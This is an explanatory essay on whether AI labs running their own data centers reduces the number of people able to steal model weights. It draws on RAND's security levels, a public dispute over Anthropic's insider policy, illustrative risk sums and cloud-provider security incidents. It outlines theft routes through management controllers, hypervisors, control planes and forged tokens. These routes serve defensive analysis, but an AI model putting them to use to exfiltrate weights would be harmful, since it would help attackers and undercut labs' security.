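# Reducing the number of people trusted with model weights as an argument for lab-controlled data centers

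## What the argument claims

A lab-controlled data center is a site where the company that develops an AI model decides who enters, who administers the machines and what those machines connect to. Many AI labs instead rent computing from an outside provider, such as Amazon Web Services, which runs the machines for them. These labs have to trust technicians and administrators they did not hire and software they did not write. One argument for lab-controlled sites is that they remove the need to trust the provider's staff and software, so fewer people could steal the model.

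### Why a copy is enough

A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, focused on weights in its study of AI security because they are the product of the computing, data and improved methods that make up nearly all of a model's cost. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who copies the finished weights avoids those costs. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture and enough computing to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network before training, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

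In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that someone who steals a model's weights can remove the safety training the lab added before release, and that the lab loses all control over who uses the model and for what. The lab also cannot recall the stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly.

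Model weights are somewhat easier to protect because of their size. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a copy has to leave over a network or on a drive. An engineer can memorize the model's architecture, however, and Thiergart noted that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. Many more employees also need to know the architecture than need to read the weights in full. Reducing the number of trusted people is therefore a more promising way to protect weights than to protect a lab's other secrets, which is why the argument concerns only weights.

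A working model exists in many copies. During training, the weights are held in the memory of the chips that update them, and the lab periodically saves versions to storage. Researchers load the finished weights to train them further or to study how the model works inside. To serve customers, the lab loads a copy onto each group of chips that answers queries. RAND lists training and research as separate environments to protect. It divides serving into the lab's own use and public use, and adds the case in which another organization runs the model on its own premises. In 2025, Thiergart said that researchers still sometimes had weights on their laptops, a practice she expected labs to scale back.

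These uses can share the same hardware. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic used most of the chips in Project Rainier, an Amazon cluster spread over three states, to answer queries, and switched some of them to training in the evening. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Serving customers accounted for less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. A lab that works this way cannot assume that its rented machines hold only released models.

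### Who runs the machines

In an ordinary cloud region, many customers share a provider's data centers. The provider's staff repair the hardware. Its management software, called the control plane, starts, stops, updates and configures machines and allocates capacity to paying customers. The lab can see the machine it rents but little of the underlying infrastructure.

A dedicated cluster gives one lab the use of a large block of machines that the provider still runs. Project Rainier comes close to this pattern. The lab no longer shares machines with other customers, which removes one way of attacking it, but the provider's technicians still work in the building and its control plane still manages the chips.

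At a lab-controlled site, the lab makes those decisions itself. CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* carried a report in June 2026 that Anthropic planned to lease and manage its own data centers, though later accounts describe outside partners handling part of the operations. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reported that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own and fund a set of new sites for which Anthropic pays rent. Control doesn't depend on ownership, since a tenant can control access and set the rules, while an owner who leaves operations to a contractor may do neither.

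### The premises

With those arrangements in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. A provider's people and tools can reach the weights on the machines that the provider runs.
2. They lose that reach when the lab runs the site.
3. The lab can then set stricter network isolation and stricter staff vetting.
4. The people whom the lab brings in add less risk than the people it removes.

Therefore the weights are safer at a lab-controlled site.

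"Reach" here means having a physical or technical path to the weights, with or without the lab's permission. A provider's repair technician normally has no authorized access but may still be able to pull a drive or attach a device to a server. The circle of trusted parties includes everyone, authorized or not, who could copy the weights against the lab's wishes, and the argument is for shrinking that circle. The circle can grow quickly when a lab rents from many providers. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, since May 2026, SpaceX among Anthropic's sources of computing. Running a model on machines from all of them would add staff from four outside companies to the circle.

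The argument is hard to assess mostly because it requires comparing the staff who leave with the staff who replace them. Any operator needs people to repair servers and guard the site. The argument depends on reducing risk, and the number of trusted people is at best a proxy for that. If a lab replaces two hundred of a provider's staff with two hundred of its own, the number stays the same, and the argument depends entirely on the lab having chosen its staff better or confined them more tightly. If the lab needs only fifty, the lower number helps, unless each of the fifty has far broader powers than any of the two hundred did.

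The argument also depends on two assumptions that its premises leave out. The first is that the lab's site is no easier for outsiders to break into than the provider's. This is not obvious, because a large provider has security staff and long practice, and RAND observes that organizations gain a variety of protections by using modern platforms and cloud providers. RAND makes that remark about organizations at the bottom of its scale, so it applies more to a young lab than to a rich one. The second assumption is that the provider's staff can't reach another copy of the model, since a thief needs only one. If a lab trains at its own site but serves the same model from rented machines, the provider's staff can still reach the copy on those machines.

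The argument also assumes that the alternative to a lab-controlled site is renting machines whose operator can access the data. Confidential computing uses hardware that is meant to prevent this access, even while the data is in use. To the extent that it works, the provider's staff already lack access to the weights, so moving to a lab-controlled site does less to reduce the number of people trusted with them.

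### How much security, and against whom

Whether this matters to a lab depends on which attackers it means to stop. RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, has become the common way to specify them. Each level describes a system that can likely withstand a certain class of attack.

| Level | Attacks that the system can likely stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
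| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts, of moderate effort or without a specific target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates, and insider threats | Major criminal hacker groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
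| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, when the weights are a priority target |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Shrinking the circle of trusted parties therefore doesn't help a lab meet SL2, but a lab aiming for SL3 or above has to consider it. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were at about the point of finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though she stressed that this was not based on anything public. Her estimate is well over a year old, but it suggests that labs were then just starting to need protection against insiders.

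RAND's suggested measures for SL3 include a secure cloud network "if applicable", so RAND does not treat that level as a reason to leave the cloud. At SL4 it adds confidential computing where available. If lab-controlled sites are necessary at all, the strongest case for them should come from the top of RAND's scale.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to say what the top security level, SL5, requires. It was published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded a year earlier that brings together security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data center companies. The task force aims to give labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The document is version 0.1, labeled "Preliminary Draft", and lists open questions on which the task force wants advice. It deals first with the measures that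 take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware. It deserves attention as a statement of what well-placed specialists think is necessary, but it is not a settled rule and includes no evidence from a working site.

Thiergart and colleagues propose defenses against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They ask for a network with no outside connections, in which the systems that need the weights directly (for training, running, fine-tuning or examining the model) sit in separate enclaves. Staff pass through graded vetting, and a two-person rule ensures that nobody is alone in the most sensitive areas. An ordinary cloud region, which a provider manages remotely for many customers at once, probably could not meet the demand for isolation, but a provider willing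 to build and staff a sealed site for one lab might.

### Who makes the argument

The argument seems to have no single author. Security specialists have mostly made its parts separately, and for purposes of their own.

RAND comes closest to making this argument, calling a reduction in the number of people with authorized access to the weights a critical component of dealing with insiders. But its example of an insider is a company employee, and it lists "vendors with access to information" under supply-chain attacks instead. (Sources differ on whether a provider's staff count as insiders.) The recommendation is therefore about the lab's own permissions. Extending it to a provider's technicians, who could reach the weights without authorization, is reasonable because a stolen copy is equally useful whoever took it, but this goes beyond what RAND recommends. RAND also gives equal prominence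 to hardening the software through which people use the weights, so that those who still have access find it harder to copy them.

Thiergart and colleagues argue for strict isolation and vetting, but they do not conclude that labs should stop using their cloud providers. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart named the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, among the parties that would have to work together to reach SL5.

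Labs may give other reasons for building their own data centers. When Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion program of data centers in Texas and New York with the infrastructure company Fluidstack, it said the main design goal was efficiency for its own workloads. It said it had chosen Fluidstack for speed, and it cited growing customer demand and some 800 permanent jobs, though the people in those jobs might also need vetting. It did not mention protecting weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the program as the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through cloud partners, so the announcement would have been a natural place to make a security case.

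Reports from 2026 point the same way. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* attributed the company's direct leases to an effort to rely less on cloud providers. UA.News, summarizing Fortune's account of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, explained that these providers also compete with the company. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of Financial Times reporting, gave lower cost as the aim of the program, called Anthropic Direct. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) comes closest to a concern about trust. It reported that Anthropic warned investors of conflicts of interest that could affect its access to computing, and noted that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms, which is a concern about what providers learn from contracts rather than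 about their access to weights.

Anthropic does not give security as a reason for its sites in any of these accounts, and the accounts do not establish the motives of OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI for theirs. A company may have motives it does not publicize, and a site it builds to save money could still make the weights harder to steal. But the motive matters to the premise that a lab that controls its own site *can* isolate the network and vet the staff more strictly. Both measures cost money and slow the work down, so a lab that moved to cut costs has an ongoing reason to do less of each.

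## How to count the people who can reach the weights

To show that moving to a lab-controlled site reduces the number of people it has to trust, a lab has to count those people before and after the move. The count depends heavily on what "access" means. In November 2025, a public dispute about Anthropic's security commitments produced two estimates of the same group, and the larger was at least twenty times the smaller.

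### Permission and reach

The dispute was about Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For models at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier on Anthropic's own scale, the company promised strong protection against most attackers trying to steal the weights. The attackers it meant to stop included corporate espionage teams and its own employees. But it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The policy did not specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

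Anthropic had not promised to stop sophisticated insiders, so a broad definition of "insider" weakened its promise by increasing the number of people it did not cover.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of the policy. He reasoned that a lab's weights are no more secure than the companies whose machines hold them. Because Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Anthropic's Claude models in many regions, he inferred that many of their ordinary data centers held copies of the weights. To get a copy, a team backed by a senior executive at one of these companies could alter the access logs, or redirect a newly started copy of the model to a machine of its choosing and read the weights from that machine's memory. That would be corporate espionage, which Anthropic had promised to withstand.

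Habryka's general principle is right, since a thief can target the least secure copy. It also applies to a building the lab runs itself. His claim about ordinary data centers is plausible, but he inferred it from where customers could use Claude and had no inside knowledge of the arrangements. Another participant replied that competent cloud companies use technical means to lock out their own staff, which would make physical access much less useful.

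Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, answered that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He thought people at partner companies with authorized access naturally counted as insiders. Habryka objected that this reading excluded some 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside it, and that he did not think thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights.

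Habryka and Karnofsky were counting different people. Habryka meant everyone who could reach the machines physically or digitally, and he assumed that almost nobody at a provider had permission to access the weights. Karnofsky meant people with that permission. He later said that he had associated "sophisticated insiders" with authorized access to the weights, and that he was not sure why the policy referred to access to *systems* instead. Habryka eventually spoke of hundreds of people, perhaps only tens, who had both the opportunity and a motive. Neither broke the numbers down by company or job, so all of these figures are informed guesses.

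A researcher who can open the weights as a file has permission and an easy way to copy them. A colleague who can only send prompts to the model has permission to use it but almost no way to copy it. A provider's repair technician may be able to reach the weights without permission. Thieves ignore permissions, so a lab that wants to know who could steal a model has to count everyone who could reach the weights, with or without permission. Karnofsky's way of counting is too narrow for that purpose. But he also guessed, without much confidence, that people who can only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out. If he is right, the broader count includes a few dangerous people and many who would almost certainly fail.

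Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, and that it had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. His statement answers the suspicion that Anthropic had relaxed its rules for cloud companies, but he did not say how many people at those companies can reach the weights. The ASL-3 protections also do not cover sophisticated insiders in any of these environments.

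Anthropic announced a rewritten version of the policy on February 24, 2026. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that the new version separates the measures Anthropic plans for itself from those it recommends to the whole industry. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. The industry recommendation extends this to protection against insiders up to and including the CEO, and refers to SL4.

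By that account, Anthropic has dropped the broad exclusion that Habryka objected to. But a rule that covers the CEO only settles how senior an insider can be, and an Amazon employee might still not count as an insider. The new policy is also easier to change because it is, as thezvi describes it, a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. In a companion post, thezvi reported that Karnofsky had advocated the move from specific commitments to aspirational goals, which fits the doubts Karnofsky expressed in 2025 about putting so much detail into the policy.

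Anthropic last updated its page on the policy on May 26, 2026. The headings on policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August cover risk thresholds, reporting dates, redaction and governance, but not insiders. A lab deciding where to keep its weights can count everyone with possible access, whoever employs them, without waiting for a better definition of an insider.

### How small the circle should be

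Specialists disagree even about how many people should have authorized access. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its study strongly asserted that a lab cannot secure its weights without aggressively cutting that number, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts argued most about measures for SL4 and SL5 that would greatly harm a lab's productivity, collaboration and culture.

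A lab would find it hard to cut this number to the low tens. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs he thought took security most seriously. He considered this far too many but accepted that these people did in some sense need access to do their jobs. They included model developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers who study how models work inside.

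Nevo supported his view with a calculation. If a lab's CEO gives 50 employees permission to read the weights in full, and is 98 percent confident in each of them, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one of them does is therefore almost two-thirds.

Nevo called the estimate "somewhat simplistic", and it probably overstates the danger. If each person has a 2 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance of a leak with 200 people is about 98 percent. If hundreds of people had access at several labs, stolen frontier models should have been common by 2024, yet RAND knew of one or two irreversible leaks of top models from any cause. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed. Nevo also did not specify a period, and 2 percent may be reasonable over a whole career but much too high for a single year. His calculation still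 shows that small individual risks add up quickly when each person could take the whole model alone.

Nevo proposed changing the kind of access people have as well as the number who have it. He pointed out that every customer of an AI company has access to the weights in a sense, because the model uses them to answer the customer's prompts. Nobody would count those millions of customers among the people trusted with the weights, since the interface gives them only the model's answers. A lab could put similar limits on its own staff.

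RAND works through one such interface, in which researchers could run any code on a secure server that holds the weights, but each could take out only a gigabyte of results a month. One researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model. Because a thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy, RAND recommends treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is. One researcher would still need about eight years to remove a model a tenth of the size. Fifty researchers who pooled their quotas would need two months, so RAND also wants a hard limit on the number of accounts. Under these rules a quick theft requires a conspiracy, so each extra person adds much less risk than in Nevo's calculation.

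### From a headcount to a risk

A lab can combine the number of people with the kind of access they have in a simple sum. For each group of people who can reach the weights, it multiplies three numbers:

yearly risk from a group ≈ number of people × chance that one of them attempts a theft in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds

The total yearly risk is roughly the sum of the groups' yearly risks. This approximation works well when the total is small, but it fails for numbers as high as Nevo's, where adding 2 percent for each of 50 people gives 100 percent instead of the correct 64 percent.

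The figures in the following example are invented. Each person, regardless of employer, is assumed to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year. The group sizes of 2,500 and 75 are the midpoints of Habryka's two ranges, although he did not offer those ranges as counts of provider staff and lab staff. The example assumes that the provider's staff rarely succeed because most of them don't know which machines hold the weights and have no password for them. The lab's staff succeed much more often because they work with the weights. The staff of a new lab-controlled site fall in between because they have no permission to use the weights but know what the building contains.

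| Group | People | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | 2,500 | 1% | 0.25% |
| Lab staff who work with the weights | 75 | 30% | 0.225% |
| Staff of the new site | 300 | 5% | 0.15% |

While the lab rents, the provider's staff and the lab's own staff together create a yearly risk of 0.475 percent. If the lab moves the model to its own site, the new site's staff replace the provider's, and the total falls to 0.375 percent. The number of people who can reach the weights drops by 85 percent, from 2,575 to 375, but the risk drops by only 21 percent, so reporting only the headcount would make the move seem about four times as effective as it is.

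This happens because the people removed from the circle each posed the least risk. In the example, 75 lab employees carry almost as much risk as 2,500 people at the provider, and they stay in the circle wherever the machines are. With 300 such employees, closer to the "hundreds" that Nevo described, the total would fall from 1.15 percent to 1.05 percent, a reduction of less than a tenth.

The gain is also easy to lose. If the new site needed 500 staff instead of 300, they would add a risk of 0.25 percent, the same as the provider's staff did, and the move would achieve nothing. The same would happen if the site kept its 300 staff but slightly more than 8 percent of their attempts succeeded instead of 5 percent. A lab might easily misjudge the success rate by that much before the building opens.

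A lab can also use the sum to compare moving with other security measures. If the lab stays with its provider and puts its own staff behind hardened interfaces, so that 10 percent of their attempts succeed instead of 30 percent, the total falls to 0.325 percent. This is lower than the total after a move, even though the number of trusted people stays the same. If technical locks on the rented machines pushed the success rate of the provider's staff below 0.6 percent, moving to the new site would make the weights less safe.

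None of this counts against lab-controlled sites in general, because with different invented numbers they would compare better. If 3 percent of attempts by the provider's staff succeeded, the move would cut the total from 0.975 percent to 0.375 percent. The case for moving depends on how much a provider's technician can do, which a headcount doesn't measure.

### Counting every copy

The example has so far assumed that the model leaves the provider's machines altogether, but often it won't. As RAND notes, a thief can still take a less secure copy kept elsewhere, so the circle of trusted parties includes everyone who can reach any copy. If the lab opens its own site and continues to serve the same model from the cloud, it adds 300 people to the circle and removes none. The total rises to 0.625 percent, which is worse than keeping the model only in the cloud or only at the new site.

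The number of people who can reach the weights depends more on where the copies are than on how many there are. Twenty copies in one data hall share the same technicians and guards, so the twentieth adds hardly anyone, whereas one copy in another company's building adds everyone there who could reach it. Habryka's observation about cloud regions therefore matters for the count, even if he was wrong about how easily someone could extract the weights.

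A model that the lab keeps only at its own site gets the full reduction, to 0.375 percent. It could be a model still in training or one the lab has decided to use only internally. Such models may be the ones most worth protecting, since competitors can't yet buy access to them. But most labs train models to sell them, and the benefit ends once cloud providers host the model.

How long the model stays off the clouds therefore matters. Suppose that a model spends the first part of a year only at the lab's site and is then available from the clouds as well, while the lab also keeps its own copy. On the invented figures, the lab does better over the year than if it had simply rented only if the model stays off the clouds for more than 60 percent of the time, or a little over seven months. With a faster release, the lab would have been safer leaving the model with the provider from the start,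 unless it moved the model off its own site at release. (This treats a theft as equally harmful at any time of year. If a theft before release is much worse, a shorter period could be enough.)

The number of trusted people thus differs for each model, and to count them a lab must first know where all the model's copies are. RAND recommends that labs at SL2 either prevent people from making copies that break the security rules or regularly search the network for such copies. At SL3, it recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed locations and requiring several people, including a key executive, to approve each new full copy. These rules are meant to prevent theft, but they would also give the lab the list of copies it needs to start counting. If researchers can still freely copy weights to other servers, the lab can't know who can reach them, even in a building it controls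 completely.

### Where the sum goes wrong

In the sum, each person decides separately, but in Habryka's scenario one executive's decision would set a whole team to work and remove the supervision that normally makes an attempt fail. He thought it about 50 percent likely that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a team capable of this, and about 6 percent likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Even if an attempt had only a one in ten chance of success, a 6 percent chance of one would add 0.6 percentage points to the yearly risk, more than all the individuals at the provider and the lab contribute together in the worked example.

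Max Hodak, an entrepreneur, argued to Habryka that the chance of Microsoft's executives ordering a theft was close to zero, because Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain, and the executives would face prison. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over emissions tests with less to gain. Hodak seems closer to the truth about ordinary business conditions, and Habryka himself called the scenario unlikely. A lab's leaders don't need to steal their own model, so a lab-controlled site largely removes the danger of a theft ordered from the top, except where an outside contractor runs the building. Someone who takes that danger seriously therefore has a much stronger reason to leave the cloud than the worked example suggests.

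The rates are guesses, and the chance of an attempt is especially hard to estimate. Nevo's 2 percent is 200 times the rate in the example. If 2 percent of people attempted a theft each year, the chance of at least one successful theft would be about 61 percent while the lab rented and 53 percent after it moved. The move would still reduce the risk. Changing the rate equally for everyone cannot change which arrangement is safer, but a difference between groups can. If the provider's staff were half as likely to attempt a theft as the new site's staff, perhaps because few of them knew they were near valuable weights, they would contribute 0.125 percent against the new staff's 0.15, and the move would slightly increase the risk. A lab can therefore compare the arrangements without knowing exactly how often people steal, but it needs a reasonable idea of whether one group is more likely than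 another to try and to succeed.

The sum also leaves out employees who never decide to steal anything but whose access is stolen. An outsider can take over an employee's laptop or password and use it to reach whatever that employee can. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who impersonate them. One participant in the 2025 dispute used this point to criticize Anthropic's old policy, doubting that a company could be well protected against organized criminals while excluding many of its technical staff, because criminals typically break in by hacking an insider.

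A lab could add these attacks to the sum by raising the chance of an attempt for each person, but then it could no longer assume that risk falls in proportion to the number of people. A spy agency that wants a particular model won't make fewer attempts just because fewer people have access. It will concentrate on those who remain, starting with whoever is easiest to hack and has the most useful access. If that person is a researcher who works with the weights every day, removing access for 2,500 of the provider's staff does little to stop the attack.

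## Which outsiders lose access when a lab runs its own site, and which keep it

The worked example gave each of the provider's 2,500 staff the same 1 percent chance of succeeding at a theft, but real staff have very different kinds of access. A guard can open a door, while an engineer who maintains the software underneath a rented machine might be able to read its memory remotely. The argument's first two premises are that a provider's people and tools can reach the weights, and that they lose this access when the lab runs the site. Both could be true of the engineer, but the second could be false of the guard, who may keep working in the same building for a new client.

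### What each layer gives access to

A lab can encrypt the weights it keeps in storage, but a machine has to decrypt them to use them, and on ordinary hardware they are then readable in the chips' memory. A thief therefore needs either a stored copy and its key or access to the memory of a running machine. The table shows who typically controls each part of a data center and what they could reach through it, though contracts vary.

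| Layer | Who holds it on rented machines | Who holds it at a lab-controlled site | What the holder could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and guards | Provider, or its landlord and security contractor | Landlord and security contractor, under the lab's rules | The machines themselves; drives, usually encrypted |
| Hardware repair | Provider's technicians and contractors | The lab's or a contractor's technicians; visiting engineers from the makers | Parts they remove; memory, if they can attach a device to a running server |
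| Firmware and remote management | Provider; the makers write much of the firmware | Lab or its contractor; the makers still write the firmware | Memory, by loading altered software beneath the lab's own |
| Host software | Provider | Lab or its contractor | Memory of every virtual machine on the server |
| Control plane | Provider | Lab or its contractor | Copies of disks; network rules; new copies of the model |
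| Key storage | Provider, unless the lab keeps its own keys | Lab | Every stored copy that the keys open |
| Support tools | Provider's engineers, wherever they work | Lab; suppliers when the lab calls them in | Logs, saved memory and whatever their commands can touch |
| Network | Provider inside the site, telecom carriers outside | Lab or its contractor inside, carriers outside | Traffic, readable if the lab hasn't encrypted it |
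| Backups | Provider | Lab, unless it rents storage elsewhere | Full copies, readable with the key |

Remote management is probably the least familiar of these layers. Most servers contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets an operator restart the machine, watch its screen and reinstall its software remotely. The controller works even when the main machine is off. Someone who controls it can start the server with altered software, which can copy the weights from memory once the lab loads them, without having to decrypt the drive. Firmware, the software built into a server's parts, offers a similar route because it runs before the lab's own programs and often beneath them.

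When a provider rents out virtual machines, a program called the hypervisor divides each physical server among them and manages their memory. On ordinary hardware, an engineer who can change the hypervisor can in principle read whatever the lab has loaded, unless technical controls block the provider's own staff. A lab can avoid the hypervisor by renting whole servers, but the provider normally still runs the management controllers on them.

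The control plane manages the machines that handle the weights, though it doesn't normally handle them itself. An engineer with enough permissions could use it to copy a machine's disk and attach the copy to another machine, or to change which machines may communicate. They could also start a new copy of the model on a server they had prepared, which is roughly the theft that Habryka described.

Encryption helps most with the physical layers. A technician who steals a drive from a rented server gets at most part of an encrypted model, and can't read any of it if the lab keeps the keys from the provider. A lab can get this protection without moving to its own site. Encryption can't protect running machines in the same way, because each needs the key to load the model. Moving to a lab-controlled site therefore removes the most risk at the layers between the hardware and the lab's own programs,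 where a person can read weights that a machine has already decrypted.

These layers probably involve a minority of a provider's staff. Suppose that 2,300 of the 2,500 people in the worked example have only physical access, and each would have a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding at an attempted theft. The other 200 administer software and would each have a 10 percent chance. If each person still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an attempt in a given year, the 2,300 contribute a yearly risk of 0.046 percent and the 200 contribute 0.2 percent, for about the same 0.25 percent total as before. On these invented figures, 8 percent of the staff account for four-fifths of the risk. A lab that took over the software and left the building to an outside company would therefore remove most of the risk from the provider's staff, while taking over only the building would remove much less.

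### When a provider's people or tools were the weak point

In one well-documented case, outsiders worked on the US Defense Department's systems without the department understanding who they were. In 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's cloud systems. The department required anyone handling its most sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Because Microsoft's workforce is global, it hired "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances, to act as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

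An engineer in China would file a ticket, and an escort would pick it up and meet the engineer on a video call. The engineer would then send commands for the escort to paste into the government's cloud. One contractor advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour that mainly required a clearance, with technical skill only preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that the escorts "would have no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

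Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that an internal process called Lockbox checked whether requests were safe. A former vice president, Pradeep Nair, pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Erickson himself thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Microsoft's statement is correct if "direct access" means typing the commands, but this is a weak safeguard when the person typing doesn't understand them. Logs are more useful, although they mostly help investigators afterward. One escort expected someone to catch a malicious update but had no idea whether that would happen before it did damage.

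ProPublica did not find that any engineer had used the arrangement for an attack, and noted that this would be hard to know. The case supports the first premise only in part. It shows that people at a provider could get commands run inside a sensitive customer's systems with little competent supervision, but not whether they could have removed terabytes of data without anyone noticing.

The case is better evidence of how hard it is to count the people with access. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escort model, but a security plan it had submitted to the Defense Department, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention China-based operations or foreign engineers. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said he probably should have known about the practice. If the Pentagon could miss an entire category of people with access, an AI lab with less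 bargaining power could too. This makes it easier to understand why Habryka and Karnofsky disagree over the number of people at Anthropic's providers.

The Defense Department was able to change the arrangement without leaving the cloud. Microsoft announced that it had stopped using China-based engineers for the department's systems, and the department then banned its technology vendors from using such staff and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. Few customers could demand as much. Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other government customers, and declined to say whether it would keep using escorts.

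Microsoft chose this system because of cost. Indy Crowley, the program manager who presented the idea to federal officials, told ProPublica that those officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the government's cloud directly. Microsoft considered this far too expensive. A lab with its own site would face the same choice whenever something broke that its staff couldn't fix.

A tool can be the weak point even when no employee is disloyal, as the theft of a Microsoft signing key shows. Microsoft's online email service lets a user into a mailbox if the user's browser presents a valid token, a small piece of data that Microsoft's identity system has signed with a secret key. In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that analysts tie to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to forge tokens and read the email of senior US officials. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange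 Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, describes in detail what went wrong.

Microsoft issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning that an active key was too old. The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key and the flaw together gave the group access to essentially any account on the service. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

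The State Department detected the intrusion before Microsoft did, in June 2023, when an alarm that its security staff had written flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alarm depended on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, including theft by an insider when Microsoft created it. It published the theory that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of memory that a machine saves when it fails, but later acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen.

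This is the best evidence for the part of the first premise about a provider's tools. The customers had made no mistake that let the group in, and they couldn't have kept the forged tokens out by managing their own staff differently. A lab that stored its weights in a cloud service could face the same danger. If the provider manages the encryption, its storage service normally decrypts a file for anyone with credentials it accepts, so a forged token might be enough to get readable weights. Stealing a frontier model would be more conspicuous than stealing email, though, because the thief would have to remove terabytes. The panel also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so Microsoft's failure doesn't show that Amazon or Google would have failed in the same way.

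On the second premise, a single key to a cloud provider's identity system could give access to a huge number of customers' systems, which makes stealing one worth years of effort to an intelligence agency. If a lab runs its own identity system, a key stolen from another company's cloud no longer gives access to the lab's systems. The lab loses this benefit if staff at the new site still log in through a cloud company's identity service, which could easily happen because a company can move its servers without changing how its employees sign in. The lab would also need people who can run its identity system well. Even Microsoft, which had run such systems for more than 20 years, made errors that the panel called avoidable.

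Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee, carried out the 2019 Capital One breach by exploiting customers' mistakes rather than an employee's access, so it is not a third example. She had left AWS in 2016, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's cloud was at the heart of the big Capital One hack*. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington, in *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, described a tool she had built to scan AWS accounts for ones that customers had set up wrongly. She used those mistakes to download data from more than 30 organizations, including the personal information of over 100 million people, and a jury convicted her in 2022.

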